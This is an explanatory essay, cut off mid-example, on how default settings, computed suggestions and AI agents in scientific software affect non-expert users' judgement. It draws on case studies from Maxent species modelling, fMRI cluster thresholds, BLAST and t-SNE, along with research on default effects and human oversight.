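# Defaults and AI suggestions in scientific software: helping non-experts without taking over their judgement

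## What these interfaces do and where the user decides

Developers of scientific software usually choose default values for its settings. Many programs now also compute values from the user's data, recommend a next step, or carry out a whole analysis on request. This help lets people use methods they have no training in. These users are non-experts in the method, though they may know the subject far better than the program's developers. Any value, option or step that a program proposes is a suggestion. The design problem is to make suggestions useful to non-experts without taking over decisions they are better placed to make.

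Maxent is a free program that estimates a species' potential range from the places where people have recorded it. *A Brief Tutorial on Maxent* (Phillips, 2017) uses the brown-throated three-toed sloth as its example. An ecologist selects a file of the sloth's recorded coordinates and a folder of maps of South American climate, elevation and vegetation, names a folder for the results, and presses "Run", without having to open the settings panel. Maxent then produces a map coloured from blue to red, with red where conditions are most likely to suit the sloth.

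That panel holds parameters, which are settings the user can change to alter how the program analyses the data. One of them, the regularization multiplier, is set to 1.0. Maxent fits a distribution over the map's grid cells to the environmental conditions at the recorded sites. If the fit is too close, the model reproduces chance features of those sites and predicts badly elsewhere, which statisticians call overfitting. According to the support pages of EcoCommons, an Australian modelling platform, regularization counters overfitting by matching the averages and variances at the recorded sites only to within a margin, and by penalising complexity. The multiplier sets the strength of the regularization. Below 1.0, the predicted range stays close to the recorded sites, while at 3, as Phillips shows, it spreads much more widely.

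To justify a value for that number, the ecologist would need to know how to test the model on held-back records, and whether the records cover the sloth's range or cluster around roads and field stations. The purpose of the map also matters, most clearly for a second parameter, the feature classes. These are the shapes of curve that the program may use to link suitability to rainfall or temperature: straight lines, parabolas, steps, or "hinges", which bend at one point. Given enough records, Maxent uses all the classes together by default, and Phillips notes that this allows it to model many complex responses accurately. *Calibrating Niche Models with Maxent*, a course exercise from the Global Biodiversity Information Facility (GBIF), has learners switch hinges off because a hinge is not a very natural response to the environment. Both positions are defensible, so the choice is a judgement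 call.

Two such models can look much alike on a map of the present. Phillips then raises average temperatures by 3 degrees Celsius and maximum temperatures by 4, as a crude stand-in for climate change. The sloth's predicted range shrinks drastically with the default features, but more of it remains with only hinges and vegetation categories. Nobody can check either map against the future, but knowledge of the animal would help. Only one record comes from a place with a maximum above 34 degrees, which might mean that sloths cannot bear the heat or that fire destroys the rainforest in hotter places. An ecologist could investigate which explanation is right, but the input files don't contain enough information to tell.

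Some presets do not look like choices. Maxent's default output is a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability of finding the species. It assumes that a typical occupied site holds, on average, one individual per sampled plot, which gives that site a value of 1 − e⁻¹, or about 0.63. The same site would get 0.5 on the program's alternative logistic scale, which assumes that the species occupies half of all possible locations. EcoCommons warns that the logistic scale's assumption is wrong for rare species. Because both values depend on such assumptions, neither is a measured frequency, even if the model fits well.

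### From a preset value to an agent

A *fixed default* is a value that the program uses, regardless of the data, unless the user changes it. The multiplier of 1.0 is one. The ecologist may see it in a box, or may never open the panel that contains it. To change it, they have to know the box exists, open the panel, type another number and run the model again. Many published studies keep the default. Good documentation makes changing it a little easier. *Parameters tab*, a manual chapter for another graphical Maxent tool, explains what each control does and when to override its default.

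A *smart default* is a value that a rule or model computes from the user's data, so it differs between data sets. Maxent's automatic choice of feature classes is one example, since it depends on the number of records. An ecologist who disagrees with the choice must untick a box and pick the classes by hand, which is harder than changing a number. The ecologist must also know the rule to tell whether it has made a poor choice. Two colleagues who both report "default settings" may have fitted different kinds of curve. The guidance text in Wallace, a graphical interface for building these models, encourages users to vary the settings and evaluate the resulting models. A more elaborate smart default could run that comparison automatically and fill in the settings that performed best.

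A *context-aware recommendation* draws on the data, the task and what the user has done so far. For example, when the ecologist loads the warmer climate maps, the software might suggest replacing monthly rainfall with annual rainfall before projecting. This would be good advice, since Phillips found that monthly rainfall helped the model fit its training records, but annual rainfall generalised better to records held back for testing. The ecologist sees the suggestion, perhaps with the reason for it, and can accept, decline or ignore it.

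Programs can also recommend more than one option. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes systems that propose a set of answers built to contain the right one with at least a chosen probability. If the set contains only one answer, the system goes ahead with it. Otherwise, a person picks from the set.

An *agent* is an AI system that chooses and carries out several steps of an analysis by itself. The ecologist types a request for the sloth's range under a warmer climate and gets back a map, perhaps with a plan, a log and a written account of the method. To make the map, the agent cleans the records, chooses the climate layers and sets the feature classes, the multiplier and the cut-off between suitable and unsuitable land. An ecologist who disagrees with one of these choices must find the step where it was made, then get that step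 changed and everything after it rerun. An objection to an early step, such as the deletion of outlying records, can invalidate the whole result.

The order from fixed default to agent only roughly tracks how much the software decides. A user who does nothing accepts either kind of default but declines a recommendation that the program has not filled in. In that respect, such a recommendation leaves more of the decision to the user than a preset does, even though it deals with more of the analysis. For someone who never opens the settings panel, a fixed default is as final as any choice an agent makes.

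It also matters which part of the work the software takes over. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages, each of which a designer can automate to a different degree: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting on the choice. Maxent drops duplicate records at the first stage and fits the model at the second. At the third, someone chooses a cut-off to divide the graded map into suitable and unsuitable land. Phillips puts usable cut-offs at roughly 1 to 20 on the program's cumulative scale, which runs to 100, and the right one depends on how many missed true sites are acceptable for the application. The fourth stage may involve only writing out the final map, or it may involve a park authority buying land.

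If the software automates the analysis and leaves the cut-off to the ecologist, the multiplier has already shaped the map to which the cut-off applies. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, describes the same problem in systems that advise officials. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) points out that a recommendation often reflects a series of intermediate steps and decisions that the person receiving it had no part in.

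### What a human in the loop needs

Designers often respond to worries about automation by keeping a "human in the loop", a person who takes part in the process and can change its result before it takes effect. Most work on what this requires concerns decisions about people, such as benefit claims, hiring and policing. None of it was written for scientific software, so applying it to the ecologist is an extension.

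Sterz and colleagues argue that a person can oversee a system effectively only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference. Epistemic access is knowing enough about the situation to see what could go wrong and what would help. Self-control includes the ability to keep paying attention. Sterz and colleagues call controls that only seem to work, such as a broken stop button, "pseudo-options". A "Reject" button is close to a pseudo-option if it leaves the ecologist with no map and no way to build one.

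At a settings panel, these conditions amount to four practical needs. The ecologist needs *information* about whether the program set a value, what that value is, and how a different one would change the map. They need *time* to look at alternatives and rerun the program. They also need the *competence* to judge those alternatives, which a non-expert in the method may lack, so the interface has to supply some of it or put the question in terms of the subject ("could sloths live where it is hotter than anywhere in your records?"). Finally, they need *a workable way to refuse* that takes minutes and leaves the rest of the analysis intact. Intentions are harder to design for, because a scientist with a deadline has some reason to prefer whichever map is ready.

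The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) lists concrete conditions for human review in an office, including a maximum workload per shift, no other tasks during review, override buttons within easy reach, plain-language summaries of the system's logic, and a task description that explicitly allows the reviewer to overrule the system. Under the checklist, a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly is not ready for use.

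A final click does not by itself meet any of these conditions. In 2017, police in Durham, England, began using a tool that graded suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision but, according to the EDPS, frequently followed the grade. The EDPS advises treating a system as fully automated when people rely that heavily on its recommendations. Similarly, Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, says in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* that a review is a token gesture unless the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the outcome and considers all the relevant data.

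### How reliance goes wrong

*Automation bias* is the tendency to favour a machine's output over other available evidence, even when that evidence is better. Romeo and Conti (2025) distinguish two resulting errors in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice without checking it. The ecologist would make this error if they let an agent delete a high-altitude sighting as a mistake when the field notes in the next folder confirm it. An error of omission is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. If the program checks only for duplicates, a record of a "wild" sloth that lived in a zoo will go into the model unless somebody checks it.

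While the bias is a tendency, *over-reliance* is the act of following a suggestion that is wrong, or that the user would have rejected after checking it. The second condition covers judgement calls. No one can mark a multiplier of 1.0 as an error the way they can a misread X-ray, but we can ask whether the ecologist would still have kept it after seeing the maps at 1, 2 and 3. *Under-reliance* is rejecting a suggestion that is right and better than one's own choice. An interface that scares users away from every default does not protect their judgement if their own settings are worse. Formulas exist for measuring both, but they require more than a count of how often people accept suggestions.

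*Anchoring* is the tendency of people's estimates to stay close to the first number they see, even when they try to correct for it. It can happen without any trust in the software. An ecologist who distrusts the default of 1.0 might try 0.8 and 1.2 and feel thorough, whereas someone who started with an empty box would have tried values from 0.5 to 4. This matters for design because a user who overrides a default can still be influenced by it.

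### Why supervising is not enough

When non-experts cannot set the parameters themselves, letting the software do it while they keep watch tends to be self-defeating. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why, though it is about operators in industrial process plants, with some examples from cockpits.

Designers automate what they can and leave the operator the rest, mainly monitoring the automatic control and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. An operator who could once bring a process to a new level smoothly, in a few actions, may set it oscillating after a long period of only watching. A takeover also demands more skill than ordinary running, because something is usually already wrong. People retrieve knowledge best when they use it often, and they come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing what happens, for which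 classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge reported a concern that the supervisors of the time, who had once run their plants by hand, were relying on skills that later generations would never acquire.

Bainbridge wrote that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task" if the computer is there because human judgement is not good enough for the job. The person then has no sound basis for deciding which of the computer's decisions to accept.

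Some of this does not carry over to scientific software. Plant operators may have only minutes or seconds to respond, while an ecologist can spend a week on a doubtful map, and Bainbridge granted that people who work without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. But the argument about knowledge seems to me to apply more strongly to scientific software, since a non-expert who begins with automatic features and moves on to an agent starts without the skill and may never develop it.

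Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of manual control in every shift. She also suggested that computers make decisions using methods and at a pace the operator can follow, even where faster methods exist. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue that the field's own standard tools of training, procedures, design and automation can also be ironic in Bainbridge's sense, making the problems they are meant to solve bigger.

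Whether an ecologist is better off with the default of 1.0 is still an open question. Without it, most beginners would guess, copy a number from someone else's paper or give up on the map, and a sensible preset is better than all three. But beginners who rely on the preset may not learn which parts of the map reflect where the sloth lives and which reflect the settings, or be able to change the settings when it matters. How large that loss is, and whether a better interface could prevent it while staying easy to start with, depends on how people act when a suggestion is wrong and what they can still do once the suggestions are taken away.

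## What scientists do with the defaults they are given

Most research on defaults comes from outside science. A typical experiment compares two versions of a form, such as one for organ donation or a retirement savings plan. People must tick a box to get an option in one version, and tick a box to decline it in the other. More people usually end up with the option when it is the default, a difference psychologists call the *default effect*.

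### Why people keep a default

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, trace the effect to ease, endorsement and endowment. Ease matters because changing a default takes effort and keeping it takes none. The ecologist mapping the sloth can type a new regularization multiplier in a second, but most of the effort is in learning what the number does, running Maxent again and deciding which of the two maps to believe.

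Endorsement means that people take a default as advice from whoever set it. This is often sensible. Maxent's developers, for example, know more about regularization than most of its users. Endorsement also depends on trust. In one experiment that Jachimowicz and colleagues cite, defaults had less influence on people who distrusted whoever designed the choice.

Endowment means that people treat the default as something they already have and compare the alternatives with it. They tend to give more weight to what they would lose by switching than to what they would gain. An ecologist who starts at 1.0 may think the map at 3 has spread too far, while a colleague who started at 3 may think the map at 1.0 has lost territory.

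The meta-analysis pools 58 comparisons with 73,675 participants. On average, making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), or about 27 percentage points for yes-or-no choices. The results varied widely, though. The default clearly raised uptake in 46 comparisons, made no clear difference in ten and lowered it in two.

Two coders also rated how strongly each study's design triggered each cause. Effects were larger where endorsement and endowment were strong, but did not vary with ease. Jachimowicz and colleagues warn against reading much into the result for ease, because hardly any of the experiments varied the effort of switching. That effort does vary in real systems. Chile, for example, replaced its tick box for refusing organ donation with a notarised statement. In scientific programs, one setting may be in a labelled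 box on the first screen while another is a command-line option documented only in the manual.

It is unclear how much of the 0.68 would remain after correcting for unpublished results. The check by Jachimowicz and colleagues raised the estimate to 0.80. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) applied a stricter method to a larger collection of studies on "nudges", which are changes to how a choice is presented. For nudges that rearrange the options, a group that includes defaults, the correction lowered the average from 0.58 to 0.12, with a credible range from 0 to 0.43. The evidence was inconclusive about whether the true average is above zero.

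Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging? 43* (2026) points out that this correction assumes the true effects form a symmetrical bell curve. Since 91% of the estimates in the collection are positive, a bell curve centred near zero requires many unpublished negative results. If most nudges do little and a few do a lot, the same data can be explained without those missing studies. Even under the model of Maier and colleagues, effects in the expected direction average 0.26. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, goes further and argues that an average over such different studies is meaningless.

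None of these analyses gives a corrected figure for defaults alone, and the studies behind them mostly concern shopping, health, money and the environment. The analyses support the view that defaults often influence people, sometimes strongly, but a software designer can't use them to predict how many ecologists will leave the multiplier at 1.0.

Scientists may be less susceptible to defaults because they have more time to decide. In *The Limits of Defaults*, White, Jiang and Albarracín (2021) ran four experiments, pooled them with four pilot studies, and found that defaults had an advantage when people had to decide quickly, but little or none when they had longer. If more time were enough to stop defaults from influencing people, published papers, which take months to write, should contain few untested defaults. But people in these experiments were shown the choice, whereas a scientist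 may never open the panel that contains the setting.

### Maxent with few records

The fullest count of what scientists do with defaults comes from species modelling. Morales, Fernández and Baca-González (2017), in *MaxEnt's parameter configuration and small samples*, searched for articles from 2013 to 2015 that used Maxent to model species' ranges. Several methodologists had warned against the program's defaults in 2011 and 2012, so any change in practice should have begun to appear by then. Of 816 articles, they kept the 244 that used 90 or fewer records of the species, and noted what each reported about two settings, the feature classes and the regularization multiplier.

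| Setting reported | Feature classes | Regularization multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 97 (39.8%) | 106 (43.4%) |
| Authors' own choice | 39 (16.0%) | 19 (7.8%) |
| Nothing reported | 108 (44.3%) | 119 (48.8%) |

The article prints 6.9% for the 19 papers with their own multiplier, but 19 of 244 is 7.8%. Only nine articles, or 3.7%, reported the authors' own values for both settings. The warnings had no visible effect over the three years. The only trend Morales and colleagues found was that a growing number of articles gave no settings at all. Only about a third of the 244 gave both settings and the locations of the records, which another researcher would need to repeat the analysis.

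The feature classes determine what relationships the model can use, which can include curves and effects that depend on the value of another variable. The multiplier sets the penalty for using them. A model with every class and a strong penalty can be simpler than one with few classes and a weak penalty, so a researcher who tests only one setting explores only part of the range of possible models.

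With few records, both settings become riskier. If there are only eight, a curve with several steps and bends can pass close to every point, including the two that are there only because a road runs past. The average rainfall at eight sites is also a poor estimate of the average across the whole range, so the model should match it loosely. Maxent partly allows for small samples by changing its automatic choice of feature classes, mostly below 80 records, but it keeps the multiplier at 1.0. Earlier studies that Morales and colleagues cite found that other values often reduced overfitting, and that the defaults were least reliable with small samples.

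To see what difference the settings make, Morales and colleagues took 20 of the articles that had used the defaults and modelled the species again. For each one they compared the default model with 72 combinations of feature classes and multipliers. They picked the best by AICc, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises complexity, more heavily when the sample is small.

The default map and the best map usually had the same general pattern, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.995, but the area they marked as suitable could differ widely. For a species with seven records, the default model marked about 144,000 square kilometres and the best model about 447,000. In four of the 20 cases, the two maps disagreed over more land than they agreed on. Neither kind of model consistently marked more land, so a reader can't correct for the default by shrinking or enlarging the range.

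This is good evidence that the settings matter, but weaker evidence that the defaults are wrong. AICc is computed from the same records used to build the model, and nobody checked whether the "best" maps predicted new sightings better. The reanalysis also doesn't support the idea that the defaults are worst for small samples. The number of records, which ranged from 7 to 76, explained almost none of the difference between the two maps, so that claim rests on the earlier studies.

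### The cluster threshold in brain imaging

In brain imaging, researchers have measured the errors that come with a default. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks brain activity in many thousands of small cubes, called voxels. Researchers run a statistical test on each voxel, and with so many tests some voxels will seem active by chance.

A common solution is to look for clusters. The researcher first picks a *cluster-defining threshold*, for example p = 0.01 or the stricter p = 0.001, and the software discards every voxel that does not pass it. Surviving voxels that touch form clusters. The software then calculates how large a cluster could easily arise by chance and reports only larger ones, so that the chance of even one false cluster in the whole brain should be 5%. A lax threshold leaves larger clusters than a strict one, but the calculation is supposed to compensate for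 that.

In 2016 Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson tested how often brain-imaging software reports false positives. They took scans of healthy people at rest and analysed them as if the people had been doing a task. Any cluster the software reported was therefore a false positive, and about 5% of the analyses should have contained one. The standard formulas performed well at a threshold of p = 0.001 but produced far too many false positives at p = 0.01. *Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018) attributes the excess to two incorrect assumptions. The formulas assume that the similarity between voxels falls off with distance along a Gaussian curve, but in real scans it extends further. They also assume that the images are equally smooth throughout the brain.

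An alternative, the permutation test, needs neither assumption, because it reshuffles the data to estimate what chance can produce. It gave the right error rate in every comparison of two groups, though not always in tests on a single group.

Critics objected that the pretended task was very simple and the same for everyone, so some of the "false" clusters might have been real activity that happened to follow the same rhythm in many people. For the 2018 paper, Eklund and colleagues therefore used two pretended tasks and, in one version, gave each person a different random order. The error rates did not fall, and with the random order they were, if anything, higher. In single-group tests on scans from Beijing, the standard formulas performed poorly even at p = 0.001.

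Scans from Oulu gave the critics' view some support, however, because signals near a large vein happened to follow the pretend tasks in many people at once. This inflated the error rate of single-group tests, even with permutation. Eklund and colleagues got the rate down to 5% only after retraining noise-removal software on the Oulu scans. The threshold was therefore one of several causes of false positives.

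In another reply, Guillaume Flandin and Karl Friston found no excess of false positives when they used a stricter threshold and resampled the scans to 3-millimetre voxels. Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017), in *Cluster failure*, pointed out that the default voxel size in two of the main packages, SPM and FSL, is 2 millimetres. They analysed 47 resting scans at several voxel sizes and found that smaller voxels gave lower p-values and more false positives. The result at 3 millimetres therefore doesn't show that analyses at the default of 2 are sound. Voxel size is also a second default that affects the error rate, and it is set during the preparation of the images, where few people would look for a statistical decision.

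The 2016 paper at first gave the impression that most of the fMRI literature was in doubt, and Eklund and colleagues issued a correction. In 2018 they estimated that about 2,500 of 23,000 published studies had combined p = 0.01 with the standard formulas. Nobody can say which of those findings are false, because few researchers have shared the data needed for a reanalysis. Eklund and colleagues advise the most scepticism towards clusters that only just reached significance. Large clusters with p-values far below 0.05 might well remain significant.

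Researchers may use a threshold of p = 0.01 because it is their software's default. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* (Yeung, 2018) covers 388 task-based studies from 2017, of which 270 used clusters. A threshold of 0.001 or stricter appeared in 70.9% of the studies that used SPM, 37.6% of those that used AFNI, and 23.1% of those that used FSL, where the default is 0.01.

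The FSL figure had hardly changed from the roughly 20% that Woo, Krishnan and Wager reported in 2014 for studies from 2010 and 2011, although their paper had recommended a threshold of 0.001. Yeung's sample ends in July 2017, so many of the researchers had probably analysed their data before the 2016 controversy and can be excused for ignoring Eklund. They still had no excuse for ignoring three years of earlier advice.

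A survey like this can't prove that the default caused the difference. Laboratories tend to adopt a package together with a set of habits, and a student may copy the threshold from a supervisor's last paper without noticing the program's default. Yeung did consider whether researchers with few participants might use a lax threshold on purpose, to avoid missing real effects, but found no relation between threshold and sample size.

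### A misleading setting name in BLAST

People sometimes cite a dispute about BLAST as another case of scientists trusting their software too much. BLAST searches databases for sequences that resemble a piece of DNA or protein. Its `max_target_seqs` option sounds like a limit on how many matches the program prints, and many biologists set it to 1 to get the best match.

*BLAST-QC* (Torkian, Hann and colleagues, 2020) explains that BLAST applies the option's limit early in the search, before the final stage of alignment, so a low value can change which sequences reach that stage. The sequence that would have scored best may drop out before BLAST has finished scoring it.

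Shah and colleagues brought the problem to wide attention in 2018. The US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI), which maintains BLAST, replied that users had misunderstood the option. It also acknowledged a bug, which it blamed on "overly aggressive optimization" introduced in 2012, and fixed it in version 2.8.1. The fix resolved nine of Shah's ten test cases. The tenth still failed because of the early limit, which was working as designed. NCBI later added a warning for values below 5.

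Here the default was the safe choice. Torkian and colleagues advise researchers to leave the option at its default and pick out the best match afterwards with a separate script, such as the one their paper introduces. The biologists who made errors had reasonably inferred what the option did from its name and changed the value. An interface that urged non-experts to set parameters themselves would have produced more of these errors, unless it also explained what the parameter did.

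### Defaults that are hard to beat

Some defaults are good. The methods t-SNE and UMAP turn complex data into a flat map on which similar items lie close together. In *Large-Scale Evaluation of Topic Models and Dimensionality Reduction Methods*, Atzberger, Cech and colleagues (2023) tested them on collections of text, where each point on the map is a document. They produced more than 46,000 maps from five collections, including emails, news reports and computer code. They scored each map on how well it preserved the structure of the original data and how clearly it separated the known categories.

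Only 13% of the t-SNE settings did better than the defaults on the first score, and 15% did on the second. For UMAP, at most 13% and 16% did. Atzberger and colleagues recommend using t-SNE with its default values. Its default learning rate is a smart default that depends on the number of documents.

The test behind these figures favoured t-SNE's defaults. t-SNE improves its map step by step, and by default it takes 1,000 steps. Atzberger and colleagues tried ten values for the number of steps, and 1,000 was the highest, so nine in ten of the competing settings stopped early, some after only 10 steps. The defaults might have looked less impressive against competitors that had all run for all 1,000 steps. The UMAP result does not have this problem, because the researchers did not vary UMAP's number of steps.

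A random forest makes predictions by combining the votes of many decision trees, each of which learns from a random sample of the data. In *The parameter sensitivity of random forests*, Huang and Boutros (2016) observe that biologists often keep the default settings because they believe the settings have little effect on the results. Huang and Boutros tested this belief by varying the number of trees, the sample size for each tree and the number of variables that a tree considers at each branch.

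Each setting received a score, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the first dataset, the task was to tell good DNA sequencing runs from bad ones. The 1,500 settings scored from 0.61 to almost 1, and the default came 174th with 0.97. In the second, the task was to use more than 12,000 measurements of gene activity to predict which lung cancer patients would die. The best of 1,000 settings scored only 0.63, and the default came 10th with 0.61. The settings matter a great deal, but the defaults scored close to the best both times.

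Huang and Boutros conclude that researchers should tune the settings for each dataset, but their own results show how tuning can go wrong. The usual method is cross-validation, in which the researcher repeatedly holds back part of the data and tests the model on it. On the sequencing data, 97% of the settings got a perfect score in cross-validation, so the scores were little help in choosing between them. A second measure broke the tie in favour of a setting with ten variables considered at each branch. When Huang and Boutros tested the models on a separate set of samples, settings with more than three variables averaged 0.88, well below the default's 0.97. A careful researcher who tuned the settings in the standard way could easily have ended up with a worse model than one who kept the defaults.

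### Which defaults did harm

The default threshold of p = 0.01 in fMRI analysis caused the clearest harm. It is also the only case in which anyone could count the errors, because Eklund and colleagues had data with no real effects to find. The threshold was part of a method meant to guarantee a 5% error rate, but that guarantee depended on assumptions that real scans do not meet. Nothing on the screen would have alerted the user, because a false cluster has the same colours and the same p-value as a real one.

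Maxent's defaults probably did some harm. They changed estimates of how much land suits a species, which people act on, and nothing on the maps showed this. But without new sightings, nobody can tell how often the default map was the worse one. With t-SNE, UMAP and random forests, using the defaults made results only slightly worse in these tests, and users who tried to improve on them could have ended up with worse results.

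Whether a default is fixed or smart doesn't seem to matter much. Maxent's feature classes are a smart default and were still criticised, while UMAP's fixed values did well. It matters more whether users would find out if the value were wrong for their data. Random forest users can find out by testing the model on new samples, but users of a cluster threshold would have to repeat something like Eklund's experiment. Defaults whose errors users are unlikely to notice need the most care from developers. The next section covers how to choose them.

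Surveys of published papers are a poor way to detect carelessness, which is also a separate matter from harm. Researchers who report using "default settings" may never have opened the settings panel. They may instead have read the manual and decided to trust the developers, kept the defaults so that their results would be comparable with other laboratories' work, or tried five alternatives and returned to the default. The large share who did not report their settings could have done any of these things or chosen their own values.

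The Maxent review allows a rough estimate of how much this matters. Morales and colleagues modelled 20 species again, trying no multiplier below 1, and the default of 1 gave the best model for ten of them. So if every researcher had tested the multiplier in the same way, about half would still have ended up with the default. Of the 125 articles that reported a multiplier, 106 (85%) used the default. The gap suggests that many researchers did not test it, although 20 species are a small basis for the comparison. Many of those 106 articles probably still used the value that testing would have given. Someone would have to watch researchers at work, or look at a log of which settings they opened and what they tried, to find out who had thought about the multiplier.

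## Deciding what to preset and how to compute a suggestion

Developers must decide how to handle each parameter before seeing most of the data users will run through the program. Three questions help sort the parameters.

A setting is suitable for a preset if one value comes close to the best on every data set, even though the exact optimum nearly always varies a little. For example, the mapping method t-SNE has an exaggeration factor, which pulls similar points together early in a run so that groups can form. In *Automated optimized parameters for T-distributed stochastic neighbor embedding improve visualization and analysis*, Belkina, Ciccolella and colleagues (2019) tested t-SNE on measurements of a million or more cells and found that any factor from 4 to 20 gave similar maps. Maxent's regularization multiplier is harder to preset. *Comparative Assessment of Habitat Suitability and Niche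 Overlap of Three Cytospora Species* found that the best multipliers for three related fungi were 0.4, 1.5 and 1.2.

*Does a bad value show in the output?* If the points in a scatter plot are too opaque, the user sees a solid blot and makes the points fainter. Other bad values can produce output that looks fine. When Belkina and colleagues ended the exaggeration phase too soon, they got a map that looked more appealing than an earlier one, but labels on the cells showed that the map had split single cell types into fragments. Without the labels, a biologist might have taken the fragments for different cell types.

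Some choices depend on the research question, such as Maxent's cut-off between suitable and unsuitable land. A team that can visit only ten sites to look for undiscovered sloths wants a high cut-off, while a planner who needs to know where a road would do no damage wants a low one. Both have the same records, so a program that uses only the records cannot suggest the right cut-off for both.

| Depends on the research question? | Best value varies? | Bad value shows? | What to do | Example |
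|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes or no | Hide it in an expert section | Exaggeration factor in t-SNE |
| No | Yes | Yes | Offer a default that is easy to change | Opacity of points in a plot |
| No | Yes | No | Compute a smart default and check the data | Regularization multiplier in Maxent |
| Yes | Yes or no | Yes or no | Make the user choose | Cut-off in Maxent |

The hardest parameters are those whose best value varies, whose errors are hard to notice, and for which nobody has a reliable rule. Asking a non-expert only replaces the developer's guess with a worse one. It is better to run the analysis at several values and report whether the conclusion changes. The sloth map could mark the land that counts as suitable at multipliers of 1, 2 and 3, and shade the areas where the result changes.

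A parameter can also move from one row to another when the data change. Perplexity in t-SNE is roughly the number of neighbours the method considers for each point. With a million cells, Belkina and colleagues gained little from raising it once the other settings were right. In *Efficient and Robust Bayesian Selection of Hyperparameters in Dimension Reduction for Visualization*, Liao, Luo and Ma (2023) found that the best perplexity for a data set of only 60 points was about 9 for keeping neighbours and groups together, but 45 for preserving distances. Developers should therefore sort their parameters using the kinds of data their users will bring.

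### How many parameters to show

In *Ten Simple Rules for Developing Usable Software in Computational Biology*, List, Ebert and Albrecht (2017) advise developers to expose only mandatory parameters (their fifth rule), because a long list confuses people and lets them enter nonsensical settings. They recommend showing a small set whose effects any user can understand and putting the rest in an expert section with thorough documentation. They also recommend conservative defaults, justified where possible, so that the program works in a wide range of situations and finishes in reasonable time. The rules are based on the researchers' experience, not on an experiment.

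Defaults also affect how a program does in comparisons with other programs. In *Essential guidelines for computational method benchmarking*, Weber, Saelens and colleagues (2019) say they kept the default parameters in several of their own comparisons because they wanted to know how the methods perform for untrained users. A program with a poor default would do badly in such a test, even if experts get good results with it.

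More options also mean more combinations for the developer to test, and ten on-off switches already allow 1,024. *Navigating the maze* (2018), a study of configurable bioinformatics software, found previously undetected faults and little guidance on how to combine options or how they would affect the results.

The argument against hiding parameters is that users can't correct developers' mistakes. Many programs for analysing cell measurements copied their t-SNE settings from tests on other data, such as images of handwritten digits. Most of them fixed the learning rate, which controls how far the points move at each step, at 200 or limited it to below about 3,000. For a million cells, Belkina and colleagues got the best results with a learning rate near 64,000.

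Users of these programs could usually change the number of steps, and they noticed that longer runs gave better maps. Belkina and colleagues worked out that this happened because most of the programs spent a quarter of the steps on the exaggeration phase, so a longer run gave that phase time to finish. The developers had locked the setting for the phase's length, and lengthening the whole run was a slow, indirect way to change it.

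Hiding a parameter is therefore much safer than locking it. An expert section keeps the first screen simple and still lets a user fix a bad value. List and colleagues also recommend logging the parameter settings, input data and software versions. The log should include hidden parameters, since nearly half of the Maxent articles that Morales and colleagues reviewed did not report the multiplier.

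### When to make the user choose

A program can also refuse to run until the user has entered a value. Economists call this an *active decision*, and the best evidence on it comes from retirement savings. In *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009) studied a large American financial company that required new employees to state on a form, within 30 days, whether they wanted to join its savings plan. In late 1997 the company replaced the form with a telephone line, and after that anyone who did nothing stayed out of the plan.

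Initial enrolment was 28 percentage points higher with the form. Three months after joining, employees who had filled it in were saving at rates that the later group took thirty months to reach. The company did not assign people to the two systems at random, and it also changed other features of the plan. Carroll and colleagues think those changes made the plan more attractive, so the form's effect may be larger than measured, but they could not separate the effect of forcing a choice from the effect of using paper.

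Their mathematical model is more useful to a software designer than the 28 points. A worker whose best savings rate is *s* starts at a default rate *d*. The worker loses κ(*s* − *d*)² each period until they change the rate, where κ is a constant, so doubling the default's distance from the best rate quadruples the loss. Changing the rate takes time, more on some days than on others, and people tend to put it off for longer than is good for them. The employer knows how the best rates are spread across the workforce but not each worker's best rate.

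If workers need similar rates, a default in the middle is usually best. If their needs vary but they procrastinate little, the best default is towards one end of the range, so that the people it suits least change it at once. If their needs differ widely and they procrastinate a lot, forced choice is best. In the model, forced choice is the extreme case of an off-centre default, equivalent to one so bad that everyone changes it immediately. In software, forced choice would be an empty box that blocks the "Run" button.

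In the model, though, everyone who acts moves straight to their best value. This is plausible for a person who knows their budget, but not for an ecologist setting a regularization multiplier for the first time. Carroll and colleagues say that defaults suit people with little financial literacy and areas where the planner knows more than the individual. The developer usually knows more about regularization, while the ecologist knows what the map is for. Which parameters to put to the user therefore depends on the research question.

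When the developer does know more, a preset can help people choose well. *Social Care Insurance*, a review, describes an experiment in which people picked health plans on a mock website. They were much better at finding the most cost-effective plan when the site had already selected it. The experiment was not about science, and it doesn't show what happens when the preselected option is wrong.

The model also covers smart defaults. If the employer can estimate each worker's best rate with some error, the same reasoning applies to the variation the estimate doesn't capture. A good rule can therefore remove the need to ask users, but asking may still be worthwhile if their needs differ widely in ways the rule doesn't account for.

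### An invented example

The following numbers are invented to show how a developer could compare the options. Suppose that 90% of data sets are ordinary and 10% are unusual, and that the developer gives each option a penalty for the time and errors it causes. The default has a penalty of 1 on an ordinary data set and 20 on an unusual one. Making a novice choose a value has a penalty of 4 on either kind.

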